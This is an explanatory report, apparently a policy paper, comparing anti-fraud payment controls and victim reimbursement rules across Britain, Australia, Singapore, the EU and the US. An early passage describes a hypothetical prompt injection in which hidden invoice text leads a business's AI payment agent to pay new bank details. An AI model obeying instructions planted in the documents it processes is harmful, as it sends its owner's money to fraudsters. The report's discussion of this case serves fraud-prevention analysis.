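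Banks seldom manage to use the exception for insufficient caution. They rejected about 1,700 claims, or 2%, on that ground in the first quarter of 2026, according to Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026). The standard may still change, as the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation for December 2026 that may cover guidance on applying it, and a decision for May 2027.

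The standard also assumes that a person makes the payment. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary* (December 2026) describes a hypothetical small business whose AI agent pays routine invoices under £1,000. A fraudster hides text in an invoice instructing the agent to use new bank details, and the agent does so. The owner never sees a suspicious message, so she has no chance to be careful. It is unclear whether the refund rule covers deception of her software.

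## The case for restricting payments

The argument for restricting payments is that a limit or a delay can protect people who do not suspect fraud, because it applies whatever they believe. A business owner whose software pays a doctored invoice suspects nothing, and neither does a customer who thinks she has recognised her bank officer's voice on the phone.

Restricting payments also protects people who have never seen a fraud-awareness campaign, and better voice clones do not weaken that protection. Several controls work mainly by keeping the money recoverable until something else ends the deception, such as a call from the victim's daughter or the real bank.

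Still, a control has to stop enough fraud to justify the trouble it causes honest payers, and the evidence on whether controls do this is patchy. Regulators and banks have published a fair amount about name checks, which depend on the payer more than most other controls do, but much less about the rest.

### How a name check works

A name check runs when somebody sets up a new payee. In the £4,000 case, the customer types a name, a sort code and an account number. Her bank sends them to the bank that holds the account, which compares the name with its own records and returns a result before she confirms the payment. There are four possible results:

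- A match means that the name fits the account.
- A close match means that it nearly fits, as when the payer types "John Smyth" instead of "John Smith". She normally sees the name on the account and can decide whether that is the person she meant.
- No match means that the name does not fit, and the payer sees a warning.
- An "unavailable" result means that the check could not run, for instance because the receiving provider does not offer it.

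What payers learn from a name check varies by country. In Australia, a payer who gets no match is not shown the name on an individual's account, for privacy reasons, but may see the name on a business account, according to the Australian Banking Association's *Banks hit major milestones as scam-fighting technology stops thousands of risky transfers* (2026). The Euro Banking Association's *Key Challenges for VOP Matching Checks* (2025) explains that under Verification of Payee (VOP), the EU's name check, payers must get the same information when the check is unavailable as when there is no match, including that the money might go to someone else's account. In all of these systems, the payer can still make the payment after seeing the warning.

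Britain made the check compulsory in stages. In August 2019 the Payment Systems Regulator ordered the six largest banking groups to introduce it, and most of their accounts had it by July 2020. The regulator's *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022) extended the requirement to about 400 other providers, with deadlines in October 2023 and October 2024. More than 320 organisations now offer the check, which covers over 99% of Faster Payments, and the regulator counts more than two million checks a day.

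European providers have had to run the check since 9 October 2025, according to *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* by Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, which operates the service. The European Payments Council's *2025* (2026) reports that its scheme, through which providers exchange the checks, gained more than 2,700 participants within six months. Members can check only each other's accounts. The council's guidance, *How should the PSPs inform the requesters (payers) about the outcome* (PSPs are payment service providers), tells them not to send requests to providers outside the scheme, so payments to those providers go unchecked.

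Australia's Confirmation of Payee service started in July 2025. Australian Payments Plus, which designed and built it, reports in *Businesses come on board as Confirmation of Payee enters its second year* (2026) that by the first anniversary people had used it more than 150 million times and over 100 institutions offered it.

### Where name checks help and how scammers get past them

The check is most useful when the payer knows whom she wants to pay and the criminal has changed only the account number, as is usual in invoice fraud. For example, a builder's customer receives a genuine-looking bill with the builder's name and someone else's account details, and the check shows that the name and account don't match. It could also help a business whose AI agent reads hidden instructions in an invoice, if the owner has set the software to stop at any result other than a match.

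The UK regulator considers the check relevant to four of the eight types of APP fraud in UK Finance's statistics: invoice fraud, impersonation of a company's boss, impersonation of banks or police, and other impersonation. These types made up about half of APP losses by value in 2021. Purchase scams, by far the most common type, are not among them, because a buyer who has never met the seller has no independent way of knowing what name to expect. The check can still catch a seller who claims to be a business. The Australian Banking Association describes a customer in Newcastle, New South Wales, who was about to pay $6,000 to an apparently legitimate firm when the account details failed to match. Branch staff suggested checking the firm's registration and insurance, and the customer returned the next day after confirming it was a scam.

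Scammers soon learned to explain a name mismatch in advance. Banks told the Payment Systems Regulator that callers often say a "new" or "safe" account cannot produce a match yet, according to its *Confirmation of Payee* (2021), a call for views on the scheme's first year. The check also runs only when the payer adds a payee, so a victim who pays in several instalments may get no name warning on the later ones.

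The other method is to avoid the mismatch. A scammer who controls a mule account in the name of Daniel Price can say that the officer handling the case is called Daniel Price. The customer types the name and gets a match, which makes the story more believable than if there were no check. Banks reported such scams as early as 2021, and some respondents to the regulator's consultation confirmed that fraudsters were exploiting the extra confidence.

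Payers also misread the results. In its response to that consultation, also titled *Confirmation of Payee* (2021), the regulator reported that customers did not always know the difference between no match, a partial match and an unavailable check. Some respondents blamed "click fatigue", in which people who see many warnings stop reading them. Finextra's *Millions of Brits risking fraud by ignoring Confirmation of Payee warnings* describes a YouGov survey of just over 2,000 people for Lloyds. In it, 8% admitted going ahead without further checks when the details are not an exact match, and fewer than half said they would check further if the result was unavailable. The people surveyed were not under pressure from a fraudster when they answered.

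French figures suggest why warning fatigue is likely. *Verification of Payee*, an article by the French investment bank Natixis CIB, reports that 80% of the 180 million transactions processed in the first month produced a match or partial match. The other 20%, about 36 million, must have produced no match or no usable answer. If fraud affects about one payment in 10,000, as the Central Bank of Ireland found, then 10,000 checks would produce roughly 2,000 of these results and cover about one fraud. The proportion should fall as payers correct old records, and it may be lower for ordinary people than for companies with long lists of suppliers. But even a tenfold improvement would leave about 200 alarms for each fraud, and a customer who has seen several false alarms has some reason to ignore the next.

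### What name checks have achieved

The check does prevent honest mistakes. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2022), a consultation on extending the scheme, found that accidentally misdirected payments fell by between a quarter and a third, as a share of Faster Payments, from the second quarter of 2020 to the end of 2021. Pay.UK, which runs the service, covers a longer period in its article *Shaping payments in Australia*, which reports that claims for payments sent to an incorrect account have fallen by 59% since the launch.

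The effect on fraud is much less certain. Scams of the four relevant types increased during 2020, when the banks were introducing the check, but so did scams in general, as the pandemic moved more of life online. To separate the check's effect from the general rise, the regulator compared scam payments sent from the six largest banking groups to providers with the check against those sent to providers without it. Relative to providers without the check, scam payments to providers with it were 10% lower by value in the third quarter of 2021 than a year earlier, and 35% lower by number of cases. Measured to the end of 2021, the reductions were 17% and 43%, and to the first quarter of 2022 they were 16% and 21%. When the regulator added one more quarter, it found no discernible effect.

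Even the early figures probably overstate the check's effect. If a scammer switches from a mule account at a bank with the check to one at a bank without it, scams fall in the first group and rise in the second, which widens the gap without preventing any scams. The regulator had evidence of such switching. The effect it estimated later disappeared, which could be because scammers had learned to explain mismatches, as four providers argued, or because a comparison across only a few quarters was too unstable to be reliable.

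The regulator extended the scheme anyway. It estimated that covering the remaining providers would prevent £6.5 million to £19 million of APP fraud and about £2 million of misdirected payments a year, at a cost of around £20 million a year. At best, the extension would roughly break even. But the regulator thought the fraud estimate was too low, because the remaining providers handled less than 5% of Faster Payments but received 15% to 20% of the relevant scams by value. Closing that gap might prevent more fraud than the first stage had.

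Dutch results look better, though they come from interested parties. Finextra's *Rabobank and Friss unlock the value of Iban-Name Check for insurers* reports that invoice fraud at Rabobank fell by 70% and incorrect transfers halved after the bank introduced an IBAN-name check in autumn 2017. A Rabobank start-up developed and sold the check. *IBAN-name check*, by PwC's consulting arm Strategy&, describes a Dutch bank where domestic invoice fraud also fell significantly but fraudulent payments moved abroad.

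Pay.UK, citing UK Finance, credits the British check with reducing losses from some types of fraud by 20% to 40%. That estimate compares losses before and after the launch, and British banks changed many other controls in those years, so the check may account for only part of the reduction.

Australian institutions mostly count abandoned payments. One told Australian Payments Plus that customers had dropped more than 570,000 payments after getting a "no match" result. More than 10,000 of these, or about 2%, were going to accounts listed on the Australian Financial Crimes Exchange, which shares information about suspected crime among financial firms. Some of the rest may have been going to criminals whom nobody had reported yet, but most probably involved typing errors, outdated names or customers who gave up and paid another way. Customers also spent about three times as long looking at a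 "no match" result as at a match, so they seem to notice the warning.

ANZ (2026), one of Australia's largest banks, reported that customers' scam losses were 24% lower from October 2025 to June 2026 than in the same months a year earlier, before the service existed. Customers abandoned more than 476,000 payments after a mismatch warning in those nine months, but ANZ attributes the fall in losses to its combined investment in prevention, detection, disruption and customer education, not to the warnings alone. In Latvia, 68% of people surveyed in February 2026 had noticed the check, and half of those said that it or a similar service had helped prevent an incorrect transfer. Latvijas Banka gives no figures for fraud losses.

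The name check seems to protect well against errors and fairly well against redirected invoices. If a caller is coaching the victim, the check gives her one more reason to doubt him but leaves the decision with her. Some respondents to the British consultation therefore proposed delaying a payment after a "no match" result, so that the payer could reconsider and her bank could investigate.

### Delays and holds

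Payments in Britain must normally reach the receiving bank by the end of the next business day, which used to leave banks little time to investigate suspicious ones. Since 30 October 2024, the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 have allowed banks up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the payer.

Suppose the customer sends the £4,000 on a Monday afternoon, and her bank's software detects a new payee, an unusually large sum and a phone call in progress. The bank has until the end of Tuesday to establish grounds for suspicion. If it does, it can hold the payment until the end of Friday, but it must tell her about the delay and what it needs from her, and cover any interest or charges that result. During those days, it can contact the receiving bank, and a trained employee can try to persuade her that the officer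 was an impostor.

A hold works well against scams that depend on haste, such as calls from fake banks and police officers. It works less well against romance scams, because a scammer who has spent two months building a relationship can wait for the hold to end. He can also warn the victim in advance that her bank will interfere. If she still insists on paying afterwards, the bank is in the same position as Barclays was with Mrs Philipp. Its terms may allow it to refuse the payment, but the hold itself only postpones the decision.

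Banks use the power or something like it. Frontier Economics collected information from firms covering 95% of the Faster Payments market and from a voluntary survey. Eight providers reported introducing holds or pauses on high-risk payments since April 2023, and about twelve reported intervening with customers more often. Some had set up specialist teams to talk to customers during a scam. Frontier produced these counts by classifying written answers itself, and they don't measure how much fraud the firms stopped.

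No good evaluation of the British hold exists. The power took effect 23 days after the refund rule, which gave banks a strong financial reason to stop the same payments, so comparing fraud before and after October 2024 cannot separate the effects of the two measures. Frontier treated the power as background to the refund rule and did not estimate the power's effect.

Receiving banks can also freeze suspicious money when it arrives, but they have to act fast, given how quickly money left the mule accounts in the Lloyds data. Frontier found that receiving providers returned the equivalent of 16% of the value of claims after the refund rule began. The large banks that had followed the earlier voluntary code got back 19%. Frontier has no comparable figure for the years before the rule, so it is unclear how much of this is an improvement.

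South Korea targets this stage by making anyone who receives a transfer of a million won (about $700) or more wait 30 minutes before withdrawing it from a cash machine. The rule affects few honest recipients, who rarely need the cash that quickly. But a mule can avoid the delay by sending the money on electronically or receiving it in smaller amounts. In the Lloyds data, only a tenth of the money left as cash, so the same rule would have delayed little of it.

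### Singapore's cooling-off periods

Singapore has gone further than Britain by making some delays automatic. After a wave of text-message phishing hit customers of OCBC, a large local bank, in December 2021, the authorities told banks to wait at least 12 hours before activating a new digital token, the software on a phone that approves payments. Criminals had been using stolen login details to set up tokens on their own phones and empty customers' accounts. The delay gives the real customer half a day to see the alert and call the bank. It mainly protects against unauthorised fraud, and would not slow the customer in the £4,000 case, who approves the payment on her own phone.

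In October 2025, Singapore's major retail banks also began to hold for 24 hours, or reject, digital transfers that would take more than half the money out of an account within a day. The rule applies to accounts with at least S$50,000. It catches sudden attempts to drain someone's savings, even when the saver makes the transfers herself.

A patient scammer could work around the rule. A victim with S$100,000 in her account could send exactly half on the first day without triggering it, and S$25,000 on the second. The remaining S$25,000 is below the threshold, so she could send it on the third day. The rule would still be useful, because the scammer would have to maintain the deception for three days instead of an afternoon, but he could take half of the savings before the bank had to do anything.

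The Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025, deals with people who refuse to believe they are being scammed. If the police have reason to think somebody is about to pay a scammer, they can order banks to restrict that person's accounts for 30 days, and can extend the order. The person can still get money for living expenses. The police are supposed to use the order only after relatives, bank staff and officers have failed to persuade the person.

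Of the controls considered here, the police power to restrict payments most directly protects victims who are convinced by the scam. It also raises the strongest objection, because it lets the police stop an adult from spending her own money lawfully on the ground that they understand her situation better than she does, and they will sometimes be wrong. The case for the power is that temporarily restricting an honest payment does limited damage, while savings sent to a scam compound are seldom recovered.

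Singapore's loss figures do not yet show whether these measures work. The police reported about S$1.1 billion in scam losses in 2024, a record, although the token delay had been in place for more than two years. In more than four-fifths of cases, victims had made the transfers themselves, which the token delay does not address. Losses fell to about S$456 million in the first half of 2025, roughly 13% less than a year earlier, but this was before the police powers and the half-balance rule took effect. There is no good evaluation of either measure.

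### Limits on transfers

A limit on payments to new payees does not depend on anyone suspecting fraud. Under a cap of £1,000 a day, a scammer would need ten days to collect £9,200, the average loss to bank and police impersonation scams in Britain. A customer who discovered the fraud on the third day, after three payments, would have lost £3,000 instead of £9,200, before any refund.

Whether a cap works depends on its details. It has to cover all new payees together, or the caller can read out ten account numbers instead of one. An increase should take effect only after a delay, because otherwise the caller will tell the customer how to raise the cap in her app. There should probably also be a monthly limit, since a cap of £1,000 a day still lets a romance scammer take £30,000 in a month. And unless banks share information, a scammer can take up to the cap from each bank where the victim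 has an account.

A low cap would also block legitimate payments, such as a house deposit or the price of a second-hand car, so banks would need to allow exceptions. But a scammer can tell a victim to claim the exception for a house deposit. Banks could require customers to visit a branch for large exceptions, where they would meet an employee in person, but branches are closing and some customers cannot travel to one.

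Narrower limits disrupt fewer legitimate payments. In interviews, some British providers told Frontier that they blocked or restricted payments to cryptocurrency firms instead of slowing all payments. In 2023, NatWest capped customers' payments to crypto exchanges at £1,000 a day and £5,000 over 30 days. Such limits are suited to investment scams because victims often buy cryptocurrency through a real exchange before sending it to a fake investment site. Scammers can get round the limits by having victims first move the money to an account at a more permissive bank and buy the cryptocurrency from there.

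No good evaluation exists of caps on new-payee or crypto payments, and a fair one would have to count the legitimate payments that customers abandoned. Banks could produce good evidence fairly easily by introducing a cap for a random half of their customers and comparing the two groups' losses, complaints and abandoned payments after six months.

### Crypto cash machines and gift cards

Some victims never make a bank transfer. Instead, a caller may send them to a cryptocurrency cash machine, often in a petrol station or convenience store. They feed in banknotes and scan a QR code that the caller has sent to their phone, and the machine sends the cryptocurrency to the caller's digital wallet. The bank sees only a cash withdrawal. Nobody can reverse the payment, and the machine's operator keeps a fee that can exceed 15%.

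Several US states have limited transactions at cryptocurrency ATMs. California has capped cash transactions at $1,000 per customer per day since January 2024. Minnesota passed a law in 2024 that limited new customers to $2,000 a day. In June 2025 Australia's financial intelligence agency introduced a limit of A$5,000 on cash deposits and withdrawals. The low American caps would most hinder the typical large loss, because a victim in California with $10,000 in cash would have to make deposits on ten separate days. Few people make large legitimate purchases at these machines because of the fees, so the caps are only a fairly small burden on honest users.

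The California cap applies to each operator separately, so a caller who stays on the phone can direct his victim from one company's machine to the next, and she could pay $4,000 in an afternoon at four of them. To prevent this, states would have to either require operators to share customer records or ban the machines.

Loss data do not show whether caps on cryptocurrency ATM transactions work. The FBI recorded about $247 million in losses involving these machines in 2024, 31% more than in 2023. California's cap began in January 2024, but the total covers the whole country, and most states had no cap at the time. A useful test would compare losses per resident in states with and without caps over several years, allowing for victims who cross a state line to use a machine. No good evaluation of this kind exists.

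Gift cards serve the same purpose for smaller sums. The scammer asks the victim to buy cards and read out the codes, then spends or resells them within minutes. Shops mostly set their own purchase limits. Best Buy, Target and Walmart agreed to reduce theirs in 2018 after an investigation by the attorneys general of New York and Pennsylvania. Victims can still go to several shops or buy on several days, and callers routinely tell them to do so. Callers also tell victims to say that the cards are presents.

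Americans reported gift-card losses of less than $100 million to the Federal Trade Commission in 2018 and more than $200 million a year by 2022. The retailers' limits did not stop the growth, although losses might have grown faster without them. Some states have adopted other measures. A 2024 Maryland law requires more secure packaging and training for shop staff. The packaging helps against thieves who copy the codes, and the training may help cashiers recognise victims, though it again relies on someone noticing the fraud.

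### Escrow

Escrow makes the seller deliver before being paid. The buyer of a £600 sofa pays a third party, which tells the seller that the money has arrived. The seller then delivers the sofa. The third party releases the money when the buyer confirms delivery or a deadline passes without a complaint. A seller with no sofa gets nothing if the buyer complains in time, however convincing the photographs and messages were.

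Escrow works better against purchase scams than a cap or a delay does. Many of these losses are too small for a daily cap to matter, and a hold of a few days may end before the parcel is due. Some marketplaces build escrow into the checkout. Vinted, a platform for second-hand clothes, holds the buyer's payment until she confirms that the item is all right or a short period passes. Deposits for rented flats could work the same way, with the money released when the tenant gets the keys.

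Escrow does not protect victims who are not buying anything, such as those of romance scams. In an investment scam, the buyer may not learn for months that the investment does not exist, and the scammer can use a fake website to confirm delivery. Safe-account scams even resemble escrow, since the victim believes that a trustworthy institution is holding her money until the danger passes.

Fraudulent sellers commonly get around these protections by persuading the buyer to leave the platform. A seller may offer a discount for a direct bank transfer or say that the platform's payment page is broken. He may instead insist on escrow and send a link to a service he runs. Cautious buyers are especially exposed to this because they want protection and think they have it. A buyer can avoid it by choosing the escrow provider herself, but escrow then depends on her following a procedure much like calling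 back on a trusted number.

Dishonest sellers can also post an empty box to generate a delivery record, and dishonest buyers can falsely claim that a sofa never arrived. The third party has to decide who is lying, and somebody has to pay for that work. For a £15 coat, both sides may refuse a fee and a wait of several days, though automatic rules handle most cases cheaply.

There is no good evaluation of how much escrow reduces fraud. Marketplaces that offer it also vet sellers, publish reviews and remove suspicious accounts, and their buyers may differ from people who send a bank transfer to a stranger. Comparing loss rates between the two groups would therefore be a poor way to measure the effect of escrow itself. Escrow is simple enough that it almost certainly stops the basic scam, in which the seller takes the money and vanishes, but it is unclear how often scammers can talk buyers out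 of using it.

The table compares the controls on their direct effects.

| Control | Scams it fits best | Must the payer still act? | Known way round | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name check | Redirected invoices, some impersonation | Yes, she must heed the warning | Explain the mismatch, or use an account that matches | Good for accidental errors. Mixed for scams: 10% to 17% lower by value at first, then no discernible effect |
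| Hold on a suspicious payment | Bank and police impersonation | Not during the hold, but she can insist afterwards | Coach her to lie to the bank, or wait | No good evaluation |
| Automatic delay, as in Singapore | Stolen logins, sudden draining of savings | No, though she may need to spot an alert | Keep transfers below the threshold | No good evaluation. Losses fell before the half-balance rule began |
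| Police restriction order | Scams whose victim will not accept the truth | No, but somebody must alert the police | Get her to pay from money that the order does not reach | No good evaluation |
| Cap on new payees or crypto payments | Impersonation, investment scams | No | Use several banks, pay over many days, or claim an exception | No good evaluation |
| Crypto cash machine cap | Scams paid in cash | No | Use several operators' machines | No good evaluation. National totals cannot test state laws |
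| Gift-card purchase limit | Small impersonation scams | No | Visit several shops | Weak. Reported losses rose after the 2018 limits |
| Escrow | Purchase scams | Yes, she must use a genuine service and check the goods | Move the sale off the platform, or fake the escrow service | Clear mechanism, no good evaluation |

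## The case for making banks reimburse victims

A cap or a hold costs a bank money and annoys its customers, so the bank gains little from imposing one if customers bear the losses from scams. Suppose a control would cost a bank £1 million a year and prevent £1.5 million of its customers' losses. Installing it would leave the bank £1 million worse off if it refunded nobody, but £500,000 better off if it refunded everybody. The main economic argument for compulsory refunds is that whoever bears a loss has a reason to prevent it, so the loss should fall on the party best able to do so. The regulator does not have to choose the control, because a bank that must refund victims will look for the cheapest way to stop scams.

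### A puzzle about cash machines

Lawyers applied this reasoning to accidents long before it was applied to banking. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi used the term "cheapest cost avoider" for the party who should pay. In computer security, the idea came from a puzzle about cash machines.

In *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson compared how British and American banks treated a customer who denied making a withdrawal. American banks had to refund her unless they could prove she was cheating. British banks told her she was lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative must have taken her card. She could hardly prove otherwise, because only the bank could inspect its own system.

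Anderson argued that this hurt the British banks as well. They kept no central record of complaints, so they could not see patterns of fraud, and dishonest employees knew they were unlikely to be caught. In 1992 a Treasury minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million withdrawals made each day. The official figure rose in steps to one in 34,000 as customers sued. Anderson's guess was one in 10,000. American banks paid some false claims, but these cost the average bank only about $15,000 a year.

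*Why Information Security is Hard* later added Norway and the Netherlands to the countries where customers had to prove the bank wrong and banks grew careless. American banks spent less on security than European ones but suffered much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. This puzzled Anderson for years. In *Security Economics*, he recalled that the economist Hal Varian recognised it as moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. People debating refunds usually worry about moral hazard among customers, but here the banks had stopped taking care.

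Anderson and Moore drew the general lesson in *The Economics of Information Security* that systems are especially likely to fail when the person guarding them does not suffer if they fail. The evidence from cash machines is suggestive, but the countries differed in more than their liability rules, and Anderson was advising the customers who were suing the British banks.

In a disputed cash-machine withdrawal, the customer had done nothing, but in the £4,000 APP fraud she typed in the payment herself. She could have prevented the loss by calling her branch, so it is less obvious that the bank is the cheapest cost avoider. The argument for refunds therefore also depends on the claim that banks can cut these losses at lower cost than millions of customers can by being more careful. That claim is more convincing for the bank that holds the criminal's account than for the victim's bank.

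### The British rules

The UK's reimbursement requirement covers payments made since 7 October 2024 through Faster Payments or CHAPS, a same-day system for large transfers. According to the Payment Systems Regulator's *APP scams reimbursement requirement* (2025), the rules protect individuals, charities with an annual income below £1 million, and businesses with fewer than ten employees and a small turnover or balance sheet.

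A victim has 13 months from the last payment to report the scam to her bank. The bank must notify the receiving provider within two hours and normally has five business days to decide the claim. It can pause that period while it waits for information, but it must close the claim within 35 business days. The receiving provider can submit evidence, but only the victim's bank decides the claim. It must refund the victim before it can ask the receiving provider for half.

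The maximum refund is £85,000 per claim, even for vulnerable customers. The regulator expected this limit to cover 99.8% of scams in full by number, and 90% by value. The few victims whose losses exceed the limit can still lose a great deal. If Mrs Philipp had sent her £700,000 to British accounts under today's rule, she could have claimed only about 12% of it.

The excess that the sending bank may keep is meant to make customers a little more careful. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Notice of maximum excess value* (2023) caps it at £100 and does not link the cap to inflation. Banks can charge less or nothing, and they cannot charge vulnerable customers.

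In the £4,000 case, the excess changes the split between the two firms as well as the customer's refund. The rules calculate the receiving provider's half as if the sending bank had charged the full £100, so a bank that waives the excess pays for it alone. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Policy clarifications* add that this does not apply if the customer is vulnerable, because the bank is not allowed to charge the excess in that case.

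| What the sending bank does | Customer gets back | Sending bank pays | Receiving provider pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges the full £100 excess | £3,900 | £1,950 | £1,950 |
| Waives the excess by choice | £4,000 | £2,050 | £1,950 |
| Cannot charge it because she is vulnerable | £4,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 |

If the receiving provider later freezes and returns some of the money, the two firms share it. In the vulnerable customer's case, recovering £600 would reduce each firm's cost to £1,700.

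The rule excludes civil disputes, such as a complaint about a genuine builder who did poor work, and payments for unlawful purposes. It also excludes transfers that the fraudster makes himself, which count as unauthorised.

The biggest gap concerns accounts in the victim's own name, which crypto investment scams often use. Her payment to her own account at an exchange does not qualify for reimbursement because she controls that account, and the cryptocurrency she then sends to the scammer is not sent over Faster Payments or CHAPS. Frontier Economics notes one exception, when the evidence shows that she did not really control the account, for example if the scammer set it up and kept the login.

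If a victim moves money from her account at one British bank to her account at another, and then on to the criminal, she is covered for the last payment. The second bank counts as the sending provider and shares the cost with the criminal's provider. The first bank pays nothing, even if her life savings left it in a single afternoon. The regulator plans to consider clearer guidance on such transfers in its next consultation.

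Within these limits, the rule has achieved its most direct aim of getting more money back to victims. Victims got back 88% of the money they claimed between October 2024 and June 2025, compared with 66% a year earlier, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PSR publishes one-year impact of APP reimbursement policy on victims* (2025). It is harder to establish whether the rule also reduced fraud.

### Why the receiving provider pays half

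Under the earlier voluntary code, a bank that had signed up was expected to refund its own customers, but the provider holding the mule account generally paid nothing. That provider had opened the account, could see money arrive from strangers and leave within minutes, and could freeze what remained. It was best placed to spot the criminal but had no direct financial reason to look. The Payment Systems Regulator gave this as its reason for splitting the cost between the two firms. It accepted that neither can detect every scam, but thought receiving providers needed a stronger incentive because they supply the accounts that fraudsters use.

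The new rule changed firms' incentives. In 2023, according to Frontier, banks that had signed the code refunded 68% of the money their customers lost, and most others refunded 17%. At those rates, a £4,000 scam cost the victim's bank about £2,720 on average if it had signed and £680 if it had not. The receiving provider paid almost nothing. Under the new rule, each firm pays about £1,950 if the claim succeeds.

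The incentive to prevent scams therefore rose from almost nothing for receiving providers and for sending banks that had rarely refunded anyone. But a bank that had signed the code now pays less for each scam its customers fall for, so it has slightly less reason to prevent them, a point Frontier makes too. Most large banks also receive stolen money, though, so their total bill could still go up.

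Splitting the cost also has a drawback. The control in the earlier example costs £1 million and prevents £1.5 million of losses, but a bank that pays half of each refund would save only £750,000 by installing it. The bank would therefore not install it, even though it is worth more than it costs. Making one firm pay the full refund would solve this for that firm but leave the other with no reason to act. Because each can stop scams in ways the other cannot, an even split is a reasonable compromise.

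The incentive also doesn't reach firms that hold later mule accounts. Under the regulator's clarifications, only the victim's payment to the first mule counts as a scam payment, so the victim's bank and that mule's provider share the cost. If the mule forwards the £4,000 to a second mule at another firm, that firm owes nothing for this scam, however suspicious the account looks. Criminals can therefore use a firm with weak checks for the second step, and it will have to pay refunds only when its accounts receive money straight from victims. This is a substantial omission, since mule accounts in the Lloyds data sent more than half of their money onwards through Faster Payments.

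### Compensation for breach of duty in Australia

The British rule requires a refund even if both banks did everything they reasonably could. Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, instead requires a firm to compensate a victim if it failed in its own duties. Stephen Jones, the minister who introduced it, told 7NEWS that liability and compensation arise "when there is a breach of obligation", as quoted in The Nightly's *Experts say Albanese's proposed telco and bank scam compensation scheme places 'burden'*.

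The framework also covers businesses other than banks. According to the Australian Treasury's *Albanese Government steps up industry protections to stop scams* (2026), the government designated banking, telecommunications and digital platforms as the first sectors in May 2026, and their duties are due to start on 31 March 2027. Under the draft rules, the duties would apply to social media and other platforms with at least 200,000 Australian users a month and more than A$1 billion in global revenue.

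Firms must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, and can face civil penalties if they do not. According to HSF Kramer (2026), a draft code would require banks to run name checks, limit high-risk transactions, try to recall stolen payments and block accounts associated with scams. Following the code would be the main evidence that a bank had taken reasonable steps, but a large bank might have to do more.

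Suppose an Australian customer loses A$8,000, roughly the sum in the £4,000 case, to a caller who spoofs her bank's number. If her phone company should have blocked the call and her bank should have held the payment, the government proposes that each pay half. If only the bank that held the mule account was in breach, it would pay everything. If all of them took reasonable steps, she would get nothing. The part played by firms outside the three sectors, such as a cryptocurrency exchange that is not a bank, would not count.

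A duty-based scheme lets a firm that takes good precautions avoid the cost, and it can cover a platform that never handles the money. But a customer would struggle to prove that a firm failed in its duties, because she does not know, for example, what her phone company's filters caught on the day of the scam. Firms would have to give her a statement about whether they complied, but they would be judging themselves, and up to four of them might disagree about whose failure mattered. If she rejected their answer, she would go to the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, the ombudsman that already handles disputes with banks.

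The government proposes that firms automatically refund verified losses below A$3,000, to avoid a long investigation of every small loss. This applies the British approach to small claims and keeps the duty-based approach for larger ones. A victim who lost A$2,900 would therefore get it back quickly, while one who lost A$3,100 might have to argue about three companies' procedures.

The details were still unsettled in late 2026. In its *Guide to Scams Prevention Framework rules and sector codes consultation* (2026), the Australian Treasury asked whether the automatic refund was sensible and whether firms should be allowed to charge an excess. The ombudsman consulted on its scam rules in September and aimed to publish the final version early in 2027, according to Mallesons' *AFCA consults on proposed Scam Rules ahead of SPF launch* (2026). Martin (2026) reported in *ASIC moves to update AFCA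 oversight ahead of scams framework* that the country's financial regulator began updating its oversight of the ombudsman in October, with scam complaints still due to start in March.

Consumer groups want Australia to move closer to Britain's approach. Consumer Action (2026) and others called for compulsory automatic refunds at a level that "meaningfully supports consumers", so that victims can avoid a complicated dispute. Daniel Mulino, the minister now responsible, told the ABC that he did not want criminals to see Australia as "a soft target", according to The Daily Aus' *Verified scam victims could automatically get up to $3,000*. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026) similarly warns that easy refunds could create a "honeypot" that attracts fraud.

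### The European Union and the United States

European Union law still gives most victims of APP fraud no right to a refund. The payment services directive of 2015 requires banks to refund unauthorised payments. Since October 2025, a euro-area bank must also refund a customer whose money went to the wrong account because the bank failed to run the name check. A customer who gets a mismatch warning and pays anyway is not entitled to this refund.

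In November 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a Payment Services Regulation that goes further. Customers would get a full refund if a fraudster posed as their bank or payment firm, provided they reported the scam to the police and the provider. Providers would also be liable for losses if they lacked adequate fraud prevention. These duties would apply only after a transition period of at least 18 months from the regulation's entry into force, so they do not yet bind banks in late 2026.

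The European design combines elements of the British and Australian ones. The customer in the £4,000 case would get an automatic refund because the caller claimed to be from her bank. Someone who paid a stranger for a non-existent sofa would have to show that a provider had failed in its duties. The argument for treating bank impersonation differently is that criminals exploit the bank's name and the way it contacts customers, which the bank can partly control. But losing her savings to a caller posing as a tax inspector does a victim about as much harm.

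American law gives the least protection to victims of authorised fraud, although Anderson used the United States as an example of well-placed liability. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 limits a consumer's losses from unauthorised transfers, which it defines as those started by someone else without her authority. If a caller tricks an American customer into reading out a passcode and then sends $5,000 from her account himself, federal regulators have treated the transfer as unauthorised, and the bank must normally refund most or all of it. If he persuades her to send the money herself, the Act does not entitle her to a refund.

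The receiving bank also faces little liability. Under the commercial code that governs wire transfers in American states, it can credit a payment by account number alone, even if the payment names someone other than the account holder, as long as it does not know about the mismatch. In Britain, by contrast, the receiving provider shares the loss whether or not it knew of a problem.

In 2024, Democrats in Congress introduced a bill to extend the Act to payments that fraudsters trick customers into making and to split the cost between the sending and receiving banks. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. Private rules provide some protection. Since 2023, Zelle, a payment network owned by large American banks, has required its members to refund victims of certain impostor scams. The banks wrote these rules and can change them, and the rules do not cover wires or cash.

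### The banks' objections

Banks say they cannot hear the conversation in which the scam takes place, so making them refund victims can look like punishing them for something they could not have known.

This is a good objection to blaming the bank, but the British rule depends instead on whether banks, taken together, can reduce losses more cheaply than customers can. The sending bank can still hold a payment that looks unusual, and the receiving provider can find the evidence it needs in the mule's account without knowing what the caller said. The objection is strongest for a romance scam in which a patient victim sends ordinary sums to an account with a long, innocent history. In such cases, the refund works more like insurance than an incentive.

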